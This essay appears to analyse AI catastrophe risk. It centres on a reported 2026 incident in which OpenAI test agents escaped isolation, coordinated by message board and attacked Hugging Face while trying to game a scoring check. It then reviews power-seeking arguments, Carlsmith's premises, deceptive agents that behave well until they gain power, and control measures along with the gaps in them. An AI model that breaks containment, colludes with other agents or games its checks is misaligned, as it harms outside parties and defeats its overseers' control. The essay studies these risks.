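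Several commentators took this view. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the hack a systems problem more than an alignment problem and would prefer to read about it in the dry style of an air-crash report. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents that are to be expected in complicated, tightly connected systems such as nuclear plants. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that words like "wanting" and "understanding" bring in assumptions about sentience and draw attention away from the company's failures.

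Olson is right that OpenAI remains responsible, and nothing in the incident shows that the agents felt anything. But although weak isolation let the agents reach Hugging Face, it doesn't explain why they went there. A conventional program given an impossible task would have stopped or returned an error. These systems looked for another way, recognised that it was forbidden and took it. No person considered their output before they acted on it, so during the test they were not tools in Karnofsky's sense.

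Someone who regards AI as an agent would see the attack as misalignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The best evidence for this explanation is a mistake the agents made. They spent days trying to defeat a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. The real scoring system can't explain this behaviour, but a goal and a false belief easily can. The agents wanted a passing score and thought that somebody would inspect their work. Dennett thought the intentional stance was for this kind of prediction.

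The goal is harder to identify. An agent that wanted only its own passing score had no reason to risk its task for the others. Many of the volunteers risked little, since their recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets, but low risk alone doesn't explain why they volunteered. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. They may also have been playing the part of loyal teammates. METR didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so we can't tell from its report which of these explanations is right.

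The agent explanation can also suggest more hostility than the evidence supports. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The goals visible in METR's report concern a test score and helping other agents, and the report shows no sign that the agents wanted power or survival for their own sake. This is only partly reassuring, since hundreds of them attacked a company in pursuit of such trivial goals.

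Someone who regards AI as an information network would point out that once the agents could communicate, they divided up the work and developed rules for sharing equipment. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. METR judged that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Some of the group's experiments required an agent to wreck its own task so that the others could learn from the result, which a lone agent can't usefully do.

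Communication also made the agents' misconduct more uniform. In AISI's tests, about a fifth of the runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds. Of the 533 agents at OpenAI that had been active on the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, which puts p at 0.9 or more and incoherence at 10% or less. The comparison is rough, because the models and tasks differed and many of the agents at OpenAI were already trying to cheat. But it shows why tests of isolated agents can mislead. Random errors tend to cancel out when agents work alone, but one agent's discovery can spread through a communicating group within hours.

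The network explanation alone does not show why the agents were so willing to accept requests. The message board carried the requests, but something in the models led them to accept, and a group of agents that declined such requests could have used the same board harmlessly. The explanation also makes it easy to see more organisation than there was. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of the rise and fall of "agent civilizations", and both Haldar and Olson criticised him for making the agents sound human. METR reports duplicated work and conflicts as well as cooperation, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

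The network also included people, whom a description of the message board can easily omit. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour that led to the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. An investigator could use the network view to examine the failures Olson wants to emphasise, by asking who could have seen those signs and why nobody acted on them.

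These explanations call for different fixes, and OpenAI plans several. According to its report, the company intends to secure its research systems, monitor what its models write as they reason, and change how it trains them. Better security would have made the attack harder even if the agents had been just as determined. Changes to training are necessary only if the models' own dispositions were part of the cause.

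## How could an AI agent cause a catastrophe?

According to the best-developed argument about AI agents and catastrophe, an agent with almost any goal has reason to stay in operation and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. A very capable agent might gain so much control this way that people could never take it back. This could happen even if the agent didn't want power for its own sake, and METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows no sign that the agents involved did.

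### Why a modest goal might lead to a search for power

Stephen Omohundro described the idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 under the name of instrumental convergence. An agent pursues an instrumental goal for the sake of something else. Bostrom claims that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same few instrumental ones, and he lists five. The bank's loan agent, if it wanted a high first-year score, would have a use for each:

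- Staying in operation: it can't approve good loans after the bank has switched it off.
- Keeping its present goal: if engineers retrain it to care about repayments over ten years, its first-year score will probably fall.
- Greater intelligence: it could predict better who will miss a payment.
- Better technology: software in the borrowers' tills could collect each payment automatically.
- More resources: with more money, it could lend borrowers their first twelve payments.

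Bostrom also holds that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily share people's goals. He argues that even a system whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi could use unlimited physical resources. It could have reason to harm people, because they might get in its way and their bodies are physical resources.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a small-scale example of AI systems learning to seize resources without being directly rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers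 could use them to get past the hiders' defences. However, nobody had tried to train the players out of this behaviour, as the developers of a commercial agent presumably would.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the claim into mathematics, in a paper they published in its final form in 2021. They use a standard model in which the world has a fixed list of possible states, the agent's actions move it from one state to another, and each state carries a reward. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

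power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of (best total reward from that state − reward of the state itself)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. The first factor turns the total reward into something like an average per step. The formula subtracts the reward of the present state because the agent can't change where it already is.

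Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room and settle in either of two places. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the "off" state is 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of the room is 2/3, because the robot can pick the better of two places, and the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. With nine places, it would be 9/10.

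This calculation assumes random rewards, but the theorem applies to any set of rewards and is based on counting the ways to rearrange them. Suppose the three states have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, in any order, and the robot cares only about where it ends up. The rewards can be assigned in six ways. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other four. If the room had 99 places and no two rewards were equal, avoiding shutdown would be best in 99% of the arrangements.

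Suppose the outcomes an agent can reach after one choice include a copy of those it can reach after another, with different states in the same roles. Then, roughly, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by the ghosts stays on one final screen, while a living player can reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most ways of rewarding the game's states therefore favour staying alive, including ways unrelated to its usual score.

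The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
- The agent follows the best possible policy for its rewards.
- The world is symmetrical enough for one set of options to contain a copy of the other.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, although designers don't choose rewards at random.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that superintelligent agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they say they haven't proved that such agents will seek power. They also show that the route to greater power can be a detour. In one small example, the action that leads to more power is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

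Later work relaxes the second assumption. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting can redirect the decision-maker towards other outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems and predicts that they will seek power under most reward functions, to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. But a system may learn to pursue something else, as the agent that ran to the coin's usual place did.

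### Whether an agent would pursue what is useful to it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims, and that a catastrophe requires a third. The first, which may be true, is that power would help agents reach many different goals. The second is that agents would pursue power. The third, which is much stronger, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. People don't try to get everything that would be useful to them. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without wanting to destroy every rival.

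J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to test the second claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she is more likely than chance to choose some acts over others. He finds three general biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, gathering resources first would delay the milk. The biases he does find can be slight. With ten possible acts, an 11% chance of choosing a particular one would count as a bias.

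One of those three biases, the one toward preserving goals, is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. A reply on the forum LessWrong is that people will probably build systems that care about their present goals, because humans roughly do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't.

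Thorstad's criticism of the theorem is more damaging. He asks what would happen if designers replaced the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting various numbers of sheep. By the theorem's way of counting, most rewards would now favour Dreamland. If that were a good prediction, designers could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. If it is a bad prediction because a sensible agent would regard these states as much the same, then the number of states is also a poor guide to whether the agent would accept shutdown.

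The second alternative seems like common sense to me only if goals are about something in particular, and the informal argument still holds under it for the same reason. An agent trying to cure cancer has no use for sheep, but it can't cure cancer while it is switched off.

Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. The forum commenter elstner says the theorems show that most agents in a certain collection would seek power, which is weaker than showing that a particular trained agent will. In elstner's view, V. Krakovna's extension of the theorems comes closer to the stronger claim.

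Carlsmith had already answered part of the objection from human behaviour. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People seem unambitious partly because power is hard for them to get, and it might be much easier for a system that can hack, persuade and copy itself. Gallow replies that the drawbacks of seeking power are just things an agent doesn't want, so nobody can assume they will be small for an agent with unknown desires. This is a good reply about Sia, but developers don't draw desires at random. They train agents to finish long, difficult jobs, and money, computing power and continued operation help with many such jobs. They also train agents not to steal or lie. Neither decision theory nor the theorem can settle which kind of training has more influence, because that is a question about actual systems.

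Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this risk, because language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system that knows the right answer may still act against it, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

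### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and it is useful because it breaks the argument into steps that people can dispute separately. He considers systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
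- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to represent what it would gain from power over people.

AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only a Go board. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it chose its words to advance an objective of its own. If it did, it would be planning even if it could only answer questions, so his definition covers some systems that Karnofsky would have called tools.

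In the table, each probability in the second column assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The third column gives their running product.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build systems with all three properties at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
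| 4. Some of them do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth and fifth premises describe the catastrophe. A power-seeking system might copy itself to other computers, steal or earn money, and pay, persuade or blackmail people to work for it. It could weaken the institutions that might stop it, and coordinate with its copies better than human groups can. Much of this could be peaceful, since a system could also gain power by selling valuable goods and services. If its objectives were long-term, it might behave well for years after deployment and defy people only once it thought they could no longer correct it. Carlsmith contrasts such a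 system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

He gives the fifth premise only a 40% probability because a trillion dollars in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than the end of human control. Serious incidents would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties, much as nuclear accidents contributed to cuts in nuclear power. But he thinks these corrections could fail if capabilities advanced very quickly, or if safer systems cost more and cautious developers fell behind.

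Carlsmith's 5% estimate dates from April 2021, before ChatGPT. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, in a note that gave no new probabilities for the premises. He had never treated the 5% as precise. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

### Changing the premises

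Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool disagrees mainly with the second premise. Carlsmith gives that premise a 20% chance of being false, because specialised systems without agentic planning might do nearly all the work. The table shows how his 2021 result changes with different numbers, which are invented for illustration.

| View | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith in 2021 | None | 5.1% |
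| AI will probably remain a tool | Premise 2 falls to 10% | 0.6% |
| AI will probably remain a tool, and people would contain most failures | Premises 2 and 5 fall to 10% | 0.2% |
| Agents are certain, but Thorstad is right that few would seek great power | Premises 1 and 2 rise to 100%, premise 4 falls to 10% | 1.5% |
| Agents are certain | Premises 1 and 2 rise to 100% | 9.9% |

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk falls to an eighth if we are confident that AI will remain a tool, and less than doubles if we are certain that it won't. Most of his remaining doubt is about what agents would do and whether people could stop them. Someone can therefore fully accept that agents will arise and still think this catastrophe unlikely.

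The 10% estimate for the second premise is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2021, because companies have since built agents in large numbers. Not all of these agents have Carlsmith's three properties, but their popularity is evidence that buyers want systems that plan and act.

Changing one premise can also change the probability of another. When Carlsmith drops the assumption of strong incentives, he lowers the probability of the third premise from 40% to 35%, since weaker demand would make a dangerous system less attractive to deploy. The 0.6% covers only catastrophes that pass through all six steps, so it leaves out other routes. Carlsmith notes, for example, that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

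### What remains if the systems are not agents

If no system plans towards objectives, the first premise is false as Carlsmith states it, and the third and fourth lose their support. He gives the example of a system that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, in certain storms, wrongly sends electricity only to town A. People in town B could die. But if the system isn't seeking power, it won't hack into other computers to serve town A better, or resist the engineers who come to fix it. The fifth and sixth premises don't lose their support in the same way, because humanity could lose power permanently through some other cause, and the loss could be just as bad.

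An agent can also be made of parts that aren't agents. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job with four systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. None of the four is trying to raise the company's earnings, but the combined system is. Drexler's services could be combined the same way. A person who reviews the plans could be a useful check, but if she approves all of them, a machine could replace her without changing which plans are carried out.

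Many limited agents could also work together, as they did at Hugging Face, and act as one powerful agent. Carlsmith counts the damage and loss of control across all systems together. Limits on the agents' goals would still help. An agent that has to finish a report by Friday gains little from controlling a country in ten years, so developers can remove much of the reason to seek lasting power by keeping tasks short and separate.

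People could also give AI agents a reason to cause a catastrophe. Obedient agents that plan operations and run surveillance would serve a general who wants to rule a country better than misaligned ones. This risk depends on whether someone with such ambitions gets hold of capable systems and whether anyone can stop him, not on instrumental convergence or the difficulty of alignment. Carlsmith deliberately leaves such cases out of his estimate, so their probability would have to be added to his 5%. A reader who divides the 5% by eight because they expect AI to remain a tool has no reason to divide the probability of these cases as well, since a tool would still do what the general decides.

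## Can very capable AI remain a tool under human control?

In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe happens only if AI systems gain power that people can't take back. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can prevent this even if AI becomes far more capable and nobody fully solves misalignment. They expect AI to transform societies gradually, as electricity did, and to leave people and organisations in charge.

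### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that intelligence is the wrong thing to worry about, and they draw the feared route to disaster like this:

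capability → power → loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People can therefore intervene only by preventing a capable system from becoming powerful or by preventing a powerful system from acting against human interests. Researchers who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person, doubt that anyone could keep such a system from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on the second approach. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the first, in which people limit what a capable system can affect.

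The bank's loan system might become the world's best judge of bakeries and still be unable to pay out more than £30,000 at a time, because improving the model doesn't raise its payment limit. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues in a September 2025 guide to the essay that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system in this way, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

A capable system may be able to get power nobody gave it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated but broke out. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the defenders will have AI too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI's help, so the bank's security staff, with good tools, should be a match for its loan agent. They say control is much easier if this is right, especially if AI doesn't become superhuman at persuasion. Their whole case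 for safety therefore depends on their predictions about what AI won't be able to do.

### Controls other than approval

Requiring a person to approve every action is the most obvious way to keep an AI system under control, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject it as a general model. Because review removes most of the benefit of automation, they expect the reviewer to become a rubber stamp or the company to lose out to a less careful rival. Leaving all safety decisions to a well-aligned model is the opposite extreme, and they don't rely on that either. They prefer methods that engineers already use on other complex systems. The bank could apply several to its loan agent:

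- Auditing: inspectors test the agent before the bank starts using it, and again every few months.
- Monitoring: a separate program watches the agent at work and alerts an officer to anything unusual, such as forty loans to one street in an hour.
- Fail-safes and circuit breakers: if the agent malfunctions, every file goes to an officer. If losses pass a set limit, payments stop. The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, led to new circuit breakers of this kind in stock markets.
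- Least privilege: the agent gets only the access its job requires, so it can read the credit register but can't edit it.
- Reversibility: payments stay pending for a day, and an officer can cancel them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones, and training systems to refer uncertain cases to a person. They expect a growing share of human work to be this kind of control, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in parts of running a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in control of the overall task.

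These controls don't depend on knowing why a system misbehaves. The pending period stops a bad payment whether the cause is a bug, a fraudster or a misaligned agent. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

It seems too confident to assume that controls will keep an AI lending agent safe, because someone still has to choose the right things to watch. If the agent offers risky borrowers a year without repayments, no losses appear for twelve months, so a circuit breaker triggered by losses doesn't trip during that time. Each payment also looks normal during the day it is pending. An auditor would catch the problem by asking what happens in the thirteenth month, but she might not think to ask. The controls do give her a year to think of it, and the payment limit restricts the damage on each loan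 in the meantime.

### Trust earned in small steps

In the best-known story about misalignment, someone tells an AI system to make as many paperclips as possible. Because power would help it do this, the system takes over the world's resources and turns them into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody would give such a system the opportunity. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that takes commands too literally would fail long before it controlled a factory.

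A sensible bank would proceed this way, but success with small loans is limited evidence of how the agent will handle large ones. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 small loans without a serious mistake. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. If a mistake costs £30,000, the average loss is at most about £30 a loan. If the bank then promotes the agent to loans of £3 million, the same mistake rate could cost £3,000 a loan. To bring the limit back down to £30, the bank would need a clean record on about 300,000 loans.

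Even that assumes the agent would treat large loans as it treats small ones. Carlsmith worried that a deceptive agent might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on further defences outside the model if detection fails. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Their example is a boat-racing program that kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race.

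These are reasons to think deception is manageable, but they don't show that defenders will stay ahead. Developers can look inside a model only as well as their methods allow, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say this advantage depends on how much people invest in such research.

### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected imprecise measurements. Later observations settled the question. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk, because if an analyst puts the risk of one in the next decade at 10%, further observation is unlikely to settle the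 matter.

By this definition a speculative risk needn't be small. If astronomers had found that the asteroid YR4 was on course for the Earth, the risk would have gone from speculative to certain. The definition supports spending money to resolve the uncertainty, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it doesn't justify treating the danger as remote in the meantime. It also fits AI less well than it fits an asteroid. Researchers may discover whether a certain way of training models produces deceptive ones, but the danger of misalignment, like that of nuclear war, also depends on what people decide to do. No measurement taken today can settle what thousands of companies and governments will choose to build and connect.

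Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the composition of the deck. Estimates of AI catastrophe have neither basis, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard figures like Carlsmith's 5% as personal judgements. This is a fair warning about the precision of his figure, and the range of his own estimates supports it. But they describe their essay as an account of the median outcome, so someone could agree that AI will probably turn out to be a normal technology and still believe, as Carlsmith did in 2021, that it has a 5% chance of ending in disaster.

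### The military exception

The essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that Narayanan and Kapoor thought needed deeper analysis. This is a large omission when assessing catastrophic risk, because their case relies on customers, courts and regulators to punish careless companies. A secret weapons programme has no customers to lose and few outsiders can inspect it. A commander who fears that an enemy will move faster also has a reason to skip small-scale tests.

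Their comparison with nuclear technology suggests that the exception matters. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but didn't race in the same way to build nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mainly harms the country that built it. They use the comparison to argue that countries won't race to deploy unsafe civilian AI, but it doesn't support the same conclusion about AI weapons.

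### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argued that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible in both areas.

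For forecasting, the limit comes from chance. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If an event has a true chance q of happening and a forecaster gives it probability p, the score she can expect is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

No forecaster can reduce the first part, because it remains even if she knows the true chance exactly. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. A forecaster who said 70% would score 0.21 on average, and one who said 60% would score 0.22. If good human forecasters are usually this close, even a superintelligence could improve on them only slightly.

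Scott Alexander, a co-author of the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, objected that there was no evolutionary pressure on the African savanna for people to become as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that they never thought biology set the limit. They say better polls and training improve human forecasts, and that AI itself may help. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of calculation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract nearly all the information in the data.

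By 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public but still about 20% worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. That gap equaled roughly a year of progress at the recent rate, and in a straight-line projection the models would match superforecasters in mid-2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. Models have beaten the public, but that doesn't contradict the prediction, and neither would matching superforecasters. The prediction will fail if models open a clear lead over teams of trained people with simple tools. Extrapolating the models' progress in a straight line can't show whether they will, because some forecasting error is irreducible and progress must slow at some point. The models' rapid improvement so far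 has made the prediction look less safe but hasn't refuted it.

The wider claim, that AI won't be more intelligent than people who use AI, is harder to test, because if people can use the newest model, every improvement in the model counts as an improvement in them too. The claim is still meaningful if we ask whether the human contributes anything. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the human doesn't, since a player can hardly do better than copy the computer's moves. If forecasters can eventually do no better than repeat the model's number, it will be misleading to call the result human performance, even though a person submits it.

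### The persuasion prediction

In a controlled 2025 study, the language model GPT-4 debated people one to one. When it had personal information about its opponents, it was more persuasive than human debaters more often than not. But the human debaters were ordinary participants, and the prediction is about trained people.

The result is also weak evidence about whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests, because changing your mind about a debating topic usually does you no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same problem with an earlier study of language models. Some of its tests asked people only whether they believed a claim. Others involved a small cost, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity voluntarily and may be glad they did. A direct test would have to persuade people to do something that really harmed them, which researchers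 could hardly attempt.

GPT-4's success doesn't refute their reason for the prediction either, since trained persuaders may be much closer to the limit than ordinary debaters. Even if AI overtook professionals at everyday persuasion, people might resist much more strongly when an action would hurt them. The person an AI agent tried to deceive during AISI's tests refused to cooperate, but one refusal is very weak evidence that others would too.

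The prediction also covers less than safety requires. A fraudster who wants a bank's password tells an employee that he works in the security department and that the password will help protect the bank. She then acts against her own interests while believing she is serving them. It may be nearly impossible for anyone to honestly persuade people to do something obviously harmful, but an AI agent seeking power would have no reason to be honest. Chatbots have also harmed users without trying to. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor mention "AI psychosis", a harmful effect of flattering chatbots, which they say surprised most observers.

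### How cautious deployment has been

Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. They examined about 50 uses of prediction in areas such as criminal justice and insurance and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and only later rearranged the factory around electric power. In 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

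Evidence from medicine supports this view. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. Evidence from self-driving cars also supports it, at least up to 2025. Waymo was the most careful of four leading companies and had the best safety results. Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive rollout, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

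Companies have been less careful in adopting AI agents. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that many had rushed to automate business processes with agents and were now discovering the limits, the costs and sometimes the legal liabilities, for example when an agent deletes a company's live data. He and his colleagues had measured the reliability of models released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

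Accuracy differs from reliability because an average doesn't show when a system fails. One agent might process 70% of loan files correctly every time and always fail on the rest, so a bank could give it only the files it handles correctly and keep the others. A second agent might have a 30% chance of failing on any file. Both would score 70% in an ordinary test, but the second would have less than a 3% chance of processing ten files without a mistake. The researchers also measured whether agents still work after small changes in their surroundings, whether they can detect their own failures, and whether people can undo the damage.

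Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks. This explains why careful firms hold back from using agents. It also means that firms that don't hold back are using agents that aren't ready, and the original argument assumed few firms would do so.

Individuals have been bolder still. In February 2026, tens of thousands of agents were posting on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems. Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, called it the first collection of agents to combine such scale with the messiness of the real world, and wondered what would happen once the agents had money and could pay people for tasks. Posting on a message board isn't an important decision, so Moltbook doesn't contradict the prediction about high-stakes uses. But it shows how quickly people will deploy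 agents when nobody requires testing first.

The attack on Hugging Face fits less well with the guide's claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and they did their damage during a test. Testing a system on low-stakes tasks protects the public only if the system can't cause harm outside the test, and a capable agent can do so if it is poorly isolated.

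A defender of the normal-technology view could reply that OpenAI itself says the guardrails on its commercial products would have been enough to detect the attack if it had used them in its laboratory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) adds that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, so the company could still switch them off. The incident therefore supports the claim that such controls can work, but weakens the expectation that organisations will use them in time, even those that should know better.

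### What the authors changed in 2026

By 2026 many readers accepted what Narayanan and Kapoor said about jobs but doubted what they said about danger. One was the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, he agreed that the economy looked as it would with a normal technology, but thought AI was abnormally risky because of its emergent abilities, which even its developers don't foresee. He concluded that governments might have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

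Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), clarifies that slow adoption protects workers from sudden replacement but doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new model without retraining staff or waiting for a regulator. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

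The 2025 guide said the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In his July keynote, Narayanan called it correct and useful unless some future discontinuity intervened, and said self-improvement could cause one. He still thinks self-improvement is unlikely to make people superfluous, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, a drug that AI designs in an afternoon may still need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. The need for trials is a good reason to expect cures to arrive slowly, but a weaker reason to expect the same of harm, because attackers don't need to run them.

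He also discussed a thought experiment in which AI systems own and run companies. He thinks such a future would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned, because it would harm human dignity and democracy, and he says that preventing it will take policy, politics and hard work. In 2025 he and Kapoor had expected people to stay in control mainly because of market forces, with regulation in support. In the keynote he puts more emphasis on the claim that people should keep control, which can be right even if they fail to do so.

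### Misuse, accidents and concentrated power

Anyone who regards AI as a normal technology will worry first about what people do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build a model nobody can misuse, because harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A persuasive email could be for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords), and the model has no way to distinguish the two. They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and staff training. They would guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

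They expect markets and regulators to prevent most accidents, as they eventually did in aviation and meatpacking, but cite social media as a case where this failed. When a car crashes, investigators can usually find out whether the product was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, so companies face few consequences for it. The same will probably be true of AI applications whose harms are diffuse.

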